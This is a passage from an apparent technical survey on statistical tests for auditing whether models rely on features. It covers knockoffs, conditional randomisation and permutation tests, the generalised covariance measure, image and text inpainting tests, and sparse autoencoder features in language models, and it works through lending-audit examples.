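### When errors make knockoffs too cautious

Candès and colleagues tested knockoffs with deliberately poor estimates of how the features vary together. They simulated 800 cases with 1,500 normally distributed features, 50 of them relevant, and aimed for a false discovery rate of 10%. They then replaced the true covariance matrix with estimates that fitted the 800 cases more and more closely.

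A standard estimate of the covariance matrix was off by nearly 50%, but the results were almost the same as with the true matrix. When the error was close to 100%, power was only slightly lower, and the false discovery rate never exceeded 10%. As the estimate approached the sample covariance, both power and the false discovery rate fell towards zero.

An overfitted covariance matrix makes the knockoff copies too similar to the originals. With more features than cases, using the sample covariance makes every copy identical to its original, so no feature can score higher than its copy. Berrett and colleagues saw something similar with the conditional randomisation test. When they estimated the feature's distribution from the audited cases themselves, the test rejected somewhat less often than it should in small samples.

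Candès and colleagues also tested knockoffs on real genetic data with simulated outcomes. They varied one setting of their covariance estimator from a tenth to ten times its proper value, which changed the average correlation by a factor of about 13. The false discovery rate still didn't significantly exceed its target.

These results are reassuring about false selections, but only for errors like the ones tested. Ignoring correlations is a different kind of error, and it is why shuffled copies lead to too many false selections. Barber and colleagues also point to examples in which copies with the right means and covariances failed because the features had heavy tails, as incomes and loan balances often do. When overfitting makes knockoffs conservative, the test may select no features only because the copies match this particular sample too closely.

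### Why audits of learned models strain the assumption

Candès and colleagues proposed the model-X assumption for situations in which researchers understand the features much better than the outcome. Geneticists, for example, have a good model of how neighbouring variants are inherited together, and many people's genomes are available without a record of the disease under study. The features also cost much less to collect than the outcome.

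In an audit for a protected attribute, the lender has the outcome, a score, for every applicant, but its log often lacks the attribute. To estimate the attribute's distribution given the other inputs, the auditor needs a separate dataset that contains both, and this may be small or describe different people. The auditor also has no theory comparable to genetic inheritance for how race should vary with income, college and repayment history.

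The estimate gets harder as the number of inputs grows. In the earlier example, 10 parameters gave a bound of 21%. A simple linear model for one feature given 1,000 others has about 1,000 parameters, and with the same 1,000 audited cases and 100,000 fitting cases, the bound exceeds 100%. Li and Liu (2023), in *Maxway CRT*, warn that loss of validity is more severe when there are many other features. *CRT* adds that in genomics and the social sciences, non-normal noise and limited subject knowledge also keep researchers from knowing the distribution. Some researchers therefore do not claim the guarantee. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a study of neural networks, borrows the idea of the CRT but uses a simple fitted regression for the conditional distribution. It reports experiments on how the test behaved, including how much artificial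 signal it could detect.

Rare combinations are a problem even when every input is discrete. Twenty yes-or-no fields have more than a million combinations, so most applicants will have a combination that no one else has, and the auditor can't shuffle the tested feature among applicants who match on everything else. Shuffling among similar applicants instead is only approximately valid. Suppose a score depends on income alone, and the auditor tests for reliance on rent by shuffling rent among everyone earning between 30,000 and 40,000. Within that group, people with higher incomes still tend to have both higher rents and higher scores, so rent appears to affect the score.

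Berrett and colleagues tested whether the length of a bicycle-hire journey depended on the type of customer, given the route and time of day. They estimated journey times from 149,912 rides in September and November 2011 and tested rides from October. Some combinations of route and time were rare, so they first discarded every October ride without enough similar rides in the other two months, which left 7,346. The test found a clear difference between members and casual riders (p = 0.001), but the result applies only to well-travelled routes. A similar step in a lending audit would discard applicants with unusual files, whom the model may treat differently.

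Populations also change after a model is deployed, though not every change matters. If more people apply from postcode 1 but its make-up stays the same, the old estimate of A given the postcode is still correct. If the make-up of the postcode changes from 85% to 90%, the auditor makes the false accusation described above, and a larger sample of old data won't prevent it. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) addresses this problem, and the excess error there depends on how accurate the estimate is for the population under audit. A lender's own decisions could change a postcode's make-up if people in a group it often rejects stop applying.

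Finally, the other inputs may almost determine the named feature. Small errors then matter more, because the redraws vary little. Suppose the auditor's probability is one percentage point too low and the audit covers 1,000 applicants with identical scores. If the true probability is 0.50, this error shifts the statistic Σ A_i f_i by 0.6 standard deviations. If it is 0.99, the shift is 2.3 standard deviations, enough to produce a false finding of reliance most of the time. A strong proxy therefore makes real reliance harder to detect and false findings more likely. If the auditor's estimate rules out a combination that some real applicants have, no redraw will contain it, and a test whose statistic responds to that combination will reject whether or not the model relies on the feature.

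## Methods that tolerate or detect a wrong feature distribution

Most methods that tolerate a wrong feature distribution add a second prediction. The auditor predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other variables, then tests whether the two sets of residuals are associated. An error in one prediction then matters only to the extent that the other is also wrong, a property called *double robustness*.

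In the earlier audit of Model P, the auditor used 0.85 instead of 0.90 as the probability that A = 1 in postcode 1. Subtracting that postcode's average score, 0.70, prevented the false accusation.

Usually the auditor has to estimate that average. When the null hypothesis is true, the product of an applicant's two residuals averages

(error in the predicted feature) × (error in the predicted outcome)

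Errors of 0.05 and 0.01 therefore shift the statistic by 0.0005 per applicant, compared with 0.035 without centring. Whether 0.0005 is small enough depends on how much the outcome varies by chance. The table compares Model P's exact scores with yes-or-no approvals that the lender draws at random with those scores as probabilities.

| Outcome | Average subtracted | False accusations, 1,000 applicants | False accusations, 10,000 applicants |
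|---|---|---|---|
| Random approvals | None | over 99% | practically 100% |
| Random approvals | 0.69 | about 3% | about 6% |
| Exact scores | 0.70 (correct) | 0% | 0% |
| Exact scores | 0.69 | over 99% | practically 100% |

Centring works well for the random approvals, but for the exact scores it works only if the average is exactly right. If the auditor subtracts 0.69 instead of 0.70, every centred score is 0.01, so the real and redrawn statistics shrink by the same factor and the p-value doesn't change.

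The same thing can happen in any audit of a deterministic model. If the model satisfies the output-level null, the other inputs completely determine its score, and the residual is only the auditor's error. Double robustness is more useful when the decisions are random, when the outcome is repayment, or when the auditor conditions on a list of permitted features that omits some of the model's inputs. An auditor with query access can instead use the holdout test, which returns a p-value of 1 for a model that ignores A, however wrong the redraws are.

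### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters built a test from the two residuals, the *generalised covariance measure* (GCM). The auditor predicts the feature and the outcome with any regression method, multiplies the two residuals for each case and computes

T = √n × (average product) / (standard deviation of the products)

In large samples, T follows a standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true, so the auditor doesn't need redraws.

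*Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (Niu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions for this. The product of the two predictions' typical errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 cases, the product should be well below 0.01, so errors of 0.05 each might be acceptable. Each error must also shrink towards zero, so an excellent prediction of the outcome cannot make up for a very poor prediction of the feature. The third condition, which Model P's scores fail, is that the products of the true residuals must have some variance.

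The GCM measures only an average association, so, like the centred statistic, it can miss effects that cancel out across postcodes. But Niu and colleagues proved that when the feature's effect does not depend on the other variables, no test has more power than the GCM against weak effects in large samples.

They also studied the distilled test when the auditor learns the feature distribution from the audited cases, as most users do. The test then loses its finite-sample guarantee, and a poor prediction of the outcome can cause many false positives. If the prediction is good, the test is doubly robust, and in large samples it is equivalent to the GCM. In small samples, or with yes-or-no outcomes, it sometimes had fewer false positives and less power than the GCM.

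The regression method strongly affected both tests. The lasso shrinks its coefficients, which leaves some of the other variables' influence in the residuals. The post-lasso, which refits an ordinary regression on the variables the lasso selected, greatly reduced false positives with some loss of power. Niu and colleagues also found that many earlier simulations, which had made model-X methods look robust, had only a weak association between feature and outcome for the tests to remove.

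### The Maxway CRT

Li and Liu's Maxway CRT uses knowledge of the outcome to change how the attribute is redrawn. Suppose an attribute depends on income and college, while the score depends on college and repayment history. The obvious approach is to redraw the attribute given income and college. Redrawing it given college and repayment history is also valid, because under the null hypothesis income carries no further information about the score.

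In general, the auditor finds one summary of the other variables that predicts the feature, h, and another that predicts the outcome, g. The redraws come from the feature's distribution given both summaries, and the statistic may use the other variables only through g and h. The false positive rate is then at most

α + 2Δ_xΔ_y + Δ_s

Δ_x and Δ_y measure how much information the summaries miss about the feature and the outcome, and Δ_s is the error in estimating the feature's distribution given the summaries. All three are total variation distances over the whole column. If they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, the bound at a 5% threshold is 13%, compared with about 37% for the ordinary CRT.

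This could suit a lender's log that records every applicant's score but the attribute for only a few, because the auditor could use the whole log to learn what predicts the score. Exact scores are again a problem, because Δ_y is close to 1 unless g determines the score exactly.

Niu and colleagues suspect that the Maxway CRT's advantage in simulations came mainly from the post-lasso. When they used the post-lasso in the distilled test too, the distilled test was more robust than the Maxway CRT. Li and Liu reply that the two sets of results are largely separate. The Maxway CRT also works with other statistics, such as importance scores from a random forest, and an auditor can combine it with the distilled statistic.

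### Permuting the observed values

The *conditional permutation test* of Berrett and colleagues reorders the observed feature values instead of drawing new ones. Unlike ordinary shuffling, it favours orders that are plausible given the other variables:

1. Pair up the cases at random.
2. For each pair, use the estimated distribution q to calculate the odds of swapping their feature values x₁ and x₂, given their other variables z₁ and z₂:

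   q(x₂ | z₁) q(x₁ | z₂) / [q(x₁ | z₁) q(x₂ | z₂)]

3. Swap each pair, or leave it alone, at random with those odds.
4. Repeat with new pairs. Berrett and colleagues used 50 rounds.

If one applicant is in postcode 1 with A = 1 and another is in postcode 0 with A = 0, the odds that they swap A values are (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.9), or 1 to 81. Two applicants from the same postcode swap half the time.

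The auditor runs these rounds once from the real column to get an intermediate column, then makes each copy with a separate run from the intermediate column. The real column and the copies are all the same number of rounds from the intermediate column, so they are exchangeable if q is correct and the null hypothesis is true. The p-value formula is the same as for the CRT.

Every copy has the same number of people with A = 1 as the real data, so some errors in the auditor's probabilities are harmless. If all the applicants come from postcode 1, it doesn't matter whether the auditor uses 0.85 or 0.90 as the probability that A = 1, because every order of the A values is equally likely either way. With two postcodes, the test remains exactly valid if the auditor's odds that A = 1 are wrong by the same factor in both.

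Other errors can still invalidate both tests. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each postcode, and the auditor uses the correct probability of 0.10 for postcode 0 but a wrong one of 0.85 for postcode 1. If the statistic is Σ A_i f_i, its observed value for Model P's scores is about 3.8 standard deviations above the average CRT redraw and 3.1 above the average permutation, so Model P would usually fail either test.

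Berrett and colleagues proved that the permutation test's worst-case excess error is no larger than the CRT's. This holds because the total variation bound on the CRT's excess error also applies to the permutation test, by the same argument, and the CRT reaches that bound for some statistic. The result does not determine which test is better for a particular statistic.

In simulations that fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, the permutation test often had far fewer false positives than the CRT. It had slightly less power when the fitted model was correct. On the bicycle-hire data, the two tests gave nearly identical p-values, such as 0.115 and 0.129 for whether journey time depended on the date. The partial confounder test, which checks whether an attribute influences a model's outputs given the true outcome, also uses this permutation method.

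### Conditional knockoffs

Sometimes the auditor knows the type of distribution but not its parameters. Huang and Janson (2019), in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning*, avoid estimating the parameters by holding fixed a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that contains all the table's information about the parameters. Once that summary is fixed, the table's distribution no longer depends on them. In the lender example, the number of people with A = 1 in each postcode is such a summary, and the auditor holds it fixed by shuffling the attribute within postcodes.

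For normally distributed features, the summary consists of the sample means and covariances. Huang and Janson combine the real features with random noise to make copies that have exactly the required sample covariances with each other and with the originals. These knockoffs control the false discovery rate in finite samples, even if the auditor doesn't know the true covariances. Huang and Janson also construct knockoffs for normal and discrete features when the auditor knows which features are directly linked.

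The method for general normal features needs more than twice as many cases as features. Cases without a recorded outcome count towards this total, but they must include every feature, so a log without the protected attribute does not help. In simulations with 1,000 features and more than 500,000 unknown parameters, conditional knockoffs had nearly as much power as knockoffs made from the true distribution, except when the number of cases was barely above the minimum.

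If the feature scores use only sums and cross-products of the data, the guarantee also has a form of double robustness, in that it holds when either the features are normal or the outcome is a linear function of them plus normal noise. But borrowers' incomes and loan balances are rarely normally distributed, and lenders rarely use linear models.

### Learned copies

When no simple family fits, researchers train neural networks to produce the copies. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) trains its generator to make the data look the same after features are swapped with their copies. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* to measure how different the two samples are. Huang and Janson describe the results of such methods as promising, particularly with few features, but note that the methods have no theoretical guarantees.

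Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found in *When Knockoffs fail* (2025) that knockoff copies that violate the swap condition can cause a "massive inflation of false positives". They proposed a diagnostic, which detected the problem, and a different way to construct knockoffs, which predicts each feature from all the others. The new construction restored error control in simulations and in tests that combined real brain-imaging data with simulated outcomes.

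*Asymptotic FDR control with model-X knockoffs* (Fan, Gao, Lv and Xu, 2025) gives a more favourable result. It examines whether copies need only match the features' moments, such as means and covariances. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026), Fan et al. establish control of the false discovery rate in large samples. This is compatible with the less favourable finding, because a rate that approaches its target as the data grow can still be far above it in a particular audit.

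### The CRT with TabPFN

Salem obtains the conditional distribution from TabPFN, a neural network that was pretrained on synthetic tables and can predict one column of a new table from the others without further training. Salem fits one TabPFN model to predict the outcome from all the features and another to predict X_j from the other features, using 80% of the cases for both, and tests on the rest. For a continuous feature, each redraw picks one of 200 predicted quantiles at random. The statistic is the average log probability (or density) that the first model assigns to the true outcomes, so the method tests the label-level null.

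Salem's redraws come from a network's prediction of the true distribution, so the p-values it calls "finite-sample valid" are guaranteed to be valid only if that prediction is correct. The synthetic tables used to pretrain the network amount to an assumption about what real tables are like. Salem acknowledges that poor predictions can cause false positives and leaves detecting them to future work.

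The evidence comes from eleven simulated datasets, with five repetitions each. The false positive rate was below 5% in nine of them, 7% in one and 10% in another. The two higher rates come from very few tests. The 7% is 1 rejection out of 15, and the 10% is 2 out of 20. If the true rate were 5%, 20 tests would still give at least 2 rejections about a quarter of the time. Over all the datasets, about 8 of 280 tests of irrelevant features (3%) rejected.

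That overall rate offers limited reassurance, because a wrong conditional distribution does the most harm when an irrelevant feature is correlated with a relevant one, and only about 10 of the 280 tests were of this kind. They came from two datasets that use the same formula for the correlated pair. The test always found the relevant feature in one dataset and never in the other. Salem gives the correlation in the first dataset as about 0.7, but the formula implies 0.995, so it is unclear how hard that test was.

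### Semi-knockoffs

The holdout test needs cases that the model was not trained on. *Semi-knockoffs* removes this requirement by running the model only with replacement values for the tested feature, two for each case. The first is the feature's predicted value given the other features, plus a prediction error taken from a random case. The second is similar, but its prediction also uses the outcome.

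If the label-level null is true, the outcome doesn't improve the prediction of the feature, so both replacements have the same distribution. If the feature matters, the second replacement tends to be closer to the real value, and the model's loss tends to be lower with it. The auditor compares the two losses across cases with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences. To screen many features, the auditor can use the average difference in loss as the score in the knockoff filter.

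The guarantees for p-values and the false discovery rate are exact if the auditor knows the two expected values of the feature, with and without the outcome. Auditors rarely know these values, although they require less information than the full distribution. For estimated values, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two distributions of losses differ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, if the predictions come from a regularised linear model and the audited model is sufficiently smooth. A Wilcoxon test on n cases can detect differences of about that size, so the bound alone does not guarantee an error rate of 5%. They conjecture that errors in the predictions rarely change which of the two losses is larger, and their simulations support this.

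In simulations with 300 cases and 50 features, the method controlled false positives and had more power than the holdout test. When the one relevant feature was strongly correlated with an irrelevant neighbour, the distilled test had little power, and a version of semi-knockoffs that averages over five sets of replacements had the most power.

The researchers also tried the method on breast cancer data with an added irrelevant feature that had a correlation of 0.6 with the original features. It selected some of the real features while controlling the error rate for the artificial one. It selected a similar number of features with random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting.

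### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can test the estimated distribution directly by comparing real and redrawn data. For example, the auditor can take cases not used in the estimate, redraw X_j in half of them, and train a classifier to tell the real rows from the altered ones. If the estimate is good, the classifier should be right about half the time on new rows. *Deep Knockoffs* uses the maximum mean discrepancy and a nearest-neighbour test, which checks whether real rows lie closer to other real rows than to rows with copies. It uses such measures mainly to compare generators, but the nearest-neighbour test also gives a threshold for rejecting a generator.

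Passing the check is informative only if the check is at least as sensitive as the audit. Suppose the auditor uses 0.89 for postcode 1 instead of 0.90. A check on 1,000 applicants, at a 5% threshold, would detect the error only about a quarter of the time. An audit of 10,000 applicants with the uncentred statistic would then wrongly flag Model P about 95% of the time.

Another check is a *negative control*, an artificial attribute that the model cannot have used. Pure random noise can reveal programming mistakes, but it is a weak test of the feature distribution because it has no relationship with the other inputs to estimate. A better control depends on those inputs, like the artificial feature in the breast cancer data. For example, the auditor could generate a fake attribute from postcode and income, estimate its distribution in the same way as for the real one, and run the test. Over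 several hundred fake attributes, about 5% or fewer should lead to rejections. Such a result shows that the method can learn relationships like the ones the auditor invented, but race may depend on the other inputs in a more complicated way.

The auditor can avoid that problem by keeping the real attribute and simulating the outcome. For example, the auditor can train a stand-in for the lender's model without the attribute and test its scores. The output-level null is true for the stand-in, so frequent rejections across different samples or stand-ins would point to a bad estimate of the attribute's distribution. The stand-in should depend strongly on the inputs that predict the attribute, or the check will be too easy to pass, as in the simulations that Niu and colleagues criticised. A second stand-in that uses the attribute would show whether the test has enough power.

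Even so, the estimate may have an error that affects the deployed model's scores but not the stand-in's. With continuous inputs, Shah and Peters's theorem implies that no check based on data alone can rule this out.

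## Testing single predictions on images, text and internal features

The tests described so far need a table of many cases with a column for the named feature. But a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, and a photograph or cover letter has no such column. Burns and colleagues designed two tests for these situations. Both replace part of a single input with artificial content, rerun the deployed model and compare the outputs.

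The part under test, x_S, could be a patch of pixels or a word, and x_-S is the rest of the input. The auditor chooses a distribution Q and draws replacements for x_S from it. For a photograph, the replacements could come from an *inpainting* program, which fills a hole in a picture with plausible content.

### Two tests for one input

The *Interpretability Randomization Test* (IRT) has four steps:

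1. Run the model on the real input and compute a statistic T from the output, such as the score for the predicted class.
2. Draw a replacement for x_S from Q given x_-S, run the model on the altered input and compute T again. Do this K times.
3. Compute the p-value as in the conditional randomisation test, counting the altered inputs with T at least as large as the real one.
4. Repeat for each part of interest, then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With N parts and a target rate α, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/N, and selects the parts with the i smallest p-values.

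The null hypothesis is that, for every threshold u, T computed on the real input is no more likely to exceed u than T computed after a replacement. Burns and colleagues use this null instead of the output-level null, which they consider always false for a dense network.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. P-values for patches of the same image are not guaranteed to meet either condition. A more conservative version controls the rate under any dependence.

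Running an image generator thousands of times for every patch is slow, so the *One-Shot Feature Test* (OSFT) uses one replacement per part. It computes

z_i = T(real input) − T(input with part i replaced)

and selects parts with the knockoff filter's threshold rule, using z_i as the score. A second draw for each part lets the test detect changes in either direction.

The proof of FDR control requires the z_i to be independent. But all the differences from one image contain the same T(real input), so an unusually high score for the real image raises them all. For several independent inputs with at most N parts each, Burns and colleagues prove a weaker FDR bound of Nα. With five patches per image and a target α of 20%, that bound is 100%.

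### Used features that pass the test

Suppose Q is the true distribution of x_S given x_-S, and the audited input is a random case from the population. The real x_S is then one more draw from Q, so the real and altered inputs are exchangeable and P(p ≤ α) ≤ α, as in the conditional randomisation test. But here the bound requires no null hypothesis about the model, so it holds even for a model that uses only x_S.

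The lender's Model D, whose score is 0.5 + 0.2A, is such a model. An applicant with A = 1 in postcode 0 scores 0.7. About 10% of the redraws also have A = 1, so the p-value is about 0.1. In postcode 1, an applicant with A = 1 gets a p-value of about 0.9. For anyone with A = 0, every redraw scores at least as high as the real input, so p = 1. With many redraws, no applicant's p-value falls below 0.05, even though the score depends only on A.

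The test can detect that the model uses a feature only when the feature's value is unusual under Q. If about half of similar applicants are women, a woman's p-value for sex can't fall much below 0.5, however heavily the model penalises women. The altered outputs are more informative than the p-value here, because even one changed score proves that a deterministic model depends on the feature.

Burns and colleagues get more power by choosing a Q that differs from the true distribution. In one benchmark, they trained a neural network to sum the absolute values of 25 features, and it learned to do this almost perfectly. Each feature had a 30% chance of being drawn from a normal distribution with mean 4, and was otherwise drawn from one with mean 0. They always used the mean-0 distribution as Q. The network uses all 25 features, but the benchmark counts a feature as important only if its value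 came from the mean-4 distribution, so selecting any other feature is a false discovery.

At a target of 20%, the one-shot test had a false discovery rate of 21.2% and found 96% of the important features. The IRT's rate was 13.9%, and it found 98%. These are error rates for spotting unusual values. No selection could have been false if "important" had meant that the network uses the feature.

Power was much lower for a second model, whose output changes only when both features in a pair are far from zero. When the features were correlated, the IRT detected none of the important ones and the one-shot test detected at most 2.5% of them.

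### Filling in images and text

Burns and colleagues then applied the one-shot test to Inception v3, an image classifier, and BERT, an early language model. These 2020 experiments used models that are now old, but anyone who uses a generator to fill in inputs still faces the same problems.

For the images, Q was an inpainting model that tends to replace objects with background. The researchers drew boxes by hand around objects, parts of objects and background in 50 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. At a target of 20%, the test selected 72 of the 222 boxes. With boxes chosen automatically, it selected 50 of 169.

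They also shifted the automatic boxes diagonally by one pixel and reran the test. The average overlap between the two sets of selections was 0.749, measured as the number of boxes in both sets divided by the number in either. Two lists of 50 boxes with that overlap would share about 43. A one-pixel shift should hardly matter to the classifier, so about one selection in seven depended on details of the filling.

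In a photograph of an airship, one selected box contained only sky. The classifier gave the airship label a probability of 0.970. Filling the box around the airship lowered this to 0.052, as expected. Filling the box of sky lowered it to 0.811 because the inpainting model had produced an unrealistic sky, so the drop was not evidence that the original sky mattered. The researchers found the mistake by looking at the filled image, which is an advantage of this method over an importance score alone.

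A valid p-value requires the generator to produce each kind of content as often as it occurs in the audited population, including the rare content that determines whether p falls below 0.05. Newer generators can probably fill a patch of sky convincingly, but a single realistic picture doesn't show whether these frequencies are correct.

A good generator can also restore the feature the auditor masked. For example, some models use a chest drain to recognise a collapsed lung. If the auditor masks only part of the drain, a good inpainting model will continue the tube across the gap, and the diagnostic model's output may not change. If the auditor masks the whole area, the filling may remove signs of the disease as well as the drain. The hip-scanner problem is harder because a scanner can leave its signature across the entire image. If the auditor masks one patch, a good generator will fill it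 to match the signature in the rest of the image.

Text has the same difficulty. Burns and colleagues trained one BERT model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 93.1% accuracy, and a second to supply replacement words by guessing a hidden word from the words around it. On 1,000 reviews containing 95,518 words, with a target false discovery rate of 15%, the test selected about 4% of the words. Many were words a reader would expect, such as "terrible" and "disappointed", but in one review the test also selected "You" and "though". With about 96 words per review, the proven bound on the false discovery rate is far above 100%, so there is no guarantee about how many of these selections were wrong.

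In a hostile review, the surrounding words make another hostile word the most likely replacement for "terrible", so a classifier that relies on such words may still give nearly the same output. If a reference letter calls an applicant "she" throughout, a language model that fills in a hidden first name will probably choose another woman's name. Auditors who want to test for reliance on sex therefore often choose the replacement names themselves. For images, Burns and colleagues suggest using a generator that changes a person's gender or skin colour while keeping the picture realistic.

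### Testing a feature with others missing

Burns and colleagues tested a classifier on a photograph of two impalas. Replacing the right one sharply lowered the classifier's probability for "impala", while replacing the left one made almost no difference. They concluded that the model did not use the left impala, but it may have been redundant only because the right one was still in the picture.

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, extend the IRT to cover such cases by letting the auditor hide other features too. The auditor picks a feature j and a set C of other features to keep at their real values. Let X̃_C be an input that keeps the features in C and draws all the rest from their distribution given C. The null hypothesis is that adding the real value of feature j makes no difference to the distribution of outputs:

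f(X̃_C∪{j}) has the same distribution as f(X̃_C)

The auditor computes a statistic from one or more inputs that keep both C and feature j, compares it with K statistics from inputs that keep only C, and calculates the p-value with the usual formula. If C contains every feature except j, this test is the IRT.

With a smaller C, the test can flag a feature that the model ignores, just as observational Shapley values give Model D's postcode some of the credit. If C is empty, fixing the postcode at 1 raises Model D's average score from 0.60 to 0.68, because the postcode helps to predict A. If the statistic were the average score over 50 draws, the test would reject almost every time.

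A feature's observational Shapley value is a weighted average, over all sets C, of

γ_C = average of f(X̃_C∪{j}) − average of f(X̃_C)

Teneggi and colleagues prove that if outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the statistic is a single output, the expected p-value for a set C is at most 1 − γ_C × K/(K + 1). The difference between two outputs is never more than 1, so its average, γ_C, can't exceed the probability that the difference is positive. A large γ_C therefore means that the output with feature j is usually the higher one, so few of the K comparisons raise the p-value.

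They also combine the tests for all sets C into one. Twice the weighted average of the p-values is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that feature j makes no difference with any set. When K is large, its expected value is at most 2 × (1 − Shapley value). This bound reaches 0.05 only when the Shapley value is at least 0.975, out of a maximum of 1. Smaller Shapley values can accompany real effects, but the bound can't establish that they are statistically significant. Running the tests directly avoids this loose bound, but 20 features require more than 500,000 sets for each feature.

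Teneggi and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects a type of infected cell in images of blood smears. They divided each image into quarters, so each quarter had eight possible sets C. In one image, a single quarter contained an infected cell. Its Shapley value was about 1 and all eight tests rejected. In another, two quarters contained infected cells and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For one of them, the tests rejected only for the four sets that left out the other infected quarter, so the IRT, which keeps all the other quarters, would not have rejected.

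The researchers filled the hidden quarters with average pixel values from the training images instead of conditional draws. The experiment therefore illustrates the logic of the tests, but it doesn't show how well they work with a learned image distribution.

### Concepts instead of pixels

A patch of pixels is often the wrong unit for an audit. An auditor can't draw a box around a person's apparent age, for example, to test whether a classifier relies on it. Teneggi and Sulam's concept tests instead use *vision-language models*, which represent pictures and words as lists of numbers in a shared space. The similarity between the list for a picture and the list for the word "stick" measures how strongly that concept is present in the picture.

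They define three null hypotheses. The first is that the model's output is independent of the concept. The second is that it is independent of the concept given the other concepts on the auditor's list. The third is that, for a single image, learning one more concept when a few are already known doesn't change the distribution of the model's output. They use testing by betting, which examines cases one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough, and they rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects the null hypothesis.

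The second hypothesis resembles the output-level null, but a short list of concepts leaves out most of what is in a picture. A listed concept can therefore be informative about an unlisted one that the model uses. If photographs with sticks are mostly taken outdoors and the model relies on grass, the test may reject the hypothesis for "stick" when "grass" is not on the list.

One of Teneggi and Sulam's experiments illustrates the difference between association and use. They trained a network to count coloured digits in artificial images, and its accuracy was above 99%. They designed the images so that the number of red threes tended to vary with the numbers of green fives and orange threes. The test for single images found that green fives were important to the predicted number of red threes whenever the image contained orange threes. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction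 highlighted only the red threes, which the researchers treat as a weakness of the heat map. But a network that looked only at red threes and counted them perfectly would give the same test result, because the number of green fives helps to predict the number of red threes.

On real photographs, they tested eight vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP, on three datasets. The first, AwA2, contains 37,322 animal photographs. For each of ten species, they tested ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks, then measured what fraction of the ten top-ranked attributes the species has. Random ranking would score 0.50 on average. The test without conditioning scored 0.65, the conditional test 0.57, and an older method that fits a linear model to the concepts 0.53. The conditional test was only slightly better than chance by this measure, but the measure is imperfect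 because a classifier may recognise tigers without using every attribute that tigers have.

On the second dataset, of bird images, the test for single images did much better, scoring 0.93 out of 1 when it conditioned on one other concept. But the researchers had chosen, from the attributes present, ones that were especially common in the bird's species, and they used human annotations as the concept values. To "add" an attribute, they sampled real images of birds that had it. Any accurate classifier will tend to give the species a higher score on such images, whichever part of the bird it relies on.

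The third dataset, Imagenette, has ten easily distinguished classes and no concept annotations, so the researchers could only measure how well the models' rankings agreed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement was 0.54 for the conditional test and 0.45 for the linear method. Agreement doesn't show that a ranking is right, since the models may all share the same association.

The conditional test also depends on an estimate of each concept's distribution given the others. Teneggi and Sulam weighted the training images by their similarity to the image being tested, so that the equivalent of 2,000 images contributed to each estimate. Imagenette has about 950 training images per class, so an estimate for a picture of a dog may draw heavily on pictures of churches and petrol pumps. Such loose conditioning can cause the same false findings as shuffling.

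### Knockoffs for a language model's internal features

Researchers have also applied knockoffs inside neural networks. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, so an auditor might look for one that represents sex or race and check whether the model uses it.

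Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The study kept the 512 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features that had the highest average activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It made normally distributed knockoff copies of these features and used a form of lasso to predict whether each review was positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the knockoff filter selected 129 of the 512 features (25.2%).

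Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the other three quarters do not. But a filter can miss relevant features, so the result doesn't show that the unselected ones carry no information. Enkhbayar also describes features that scored below their copies as misleading, though about half of all null features should do so by chance. The selected features scored 5.4 times as high as the others on average, but this isn't evidence that the filter worked, because it selects the features with the highest scores.

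The copies are a more serious problem. A sparse feature is exactly zero on many inputs, but a normally distributed copy almost never is. The third-highest-scoring feature, for example, was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. Its zeros distinguish it from its copy, so swapping the two would change the joint distribution, which valid knockoffs must leave unchanged. The paper says in one place that its method does not assume normality, but its abstract acknowledges the normal approximation. It reports no simulation with known null features, so the actual false discovery rate could be well above 10%, or below it.

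Even perfect copies would not show whether Pythia uses the selected features. The outcome in this study is the sentiment people assigned to the reviews, so the filter tests the label-level null. A feature could help predict that label without affecting the words the model produces. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association does not imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

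### From predicting to using

Switching the outcome from the human label to the model's own output does not fully solve this problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores computed only from natural activity and outputs generally do not determine the effect of changing a feature. Two networks can behave identically on all the activity that real prompts produce, yet respond differently to an edit that takes the activity outside that range. Similarly, when the postcode is a perfect proxy for the attribute, the lender's two models behave identically on real data but can respond differently to an edit that changes one without the other.

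Guo and colleagues tested four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. For each feature that a statistical importance method had selected, they fitted a linear model to predict the probability of the right answer from that feature. They then calculated the effect of a small direct change to the feature. In the median case, this effect was only 3% to 5% of what the linear fit implied.

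They also deleted features one at a time. Among deletions that changed the output, the linear fit predicted the right direction in 17% to 35% of cases. A calculation from the network's gradients, which measure its sensitivity to small changes, was right in 91% to 97%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the linear fit, which used only the last position in the prompt. Many features were never active there, so the fit predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong.

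In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that the importance method ranked first barely changed this probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates those results but is not separate evidence for them.

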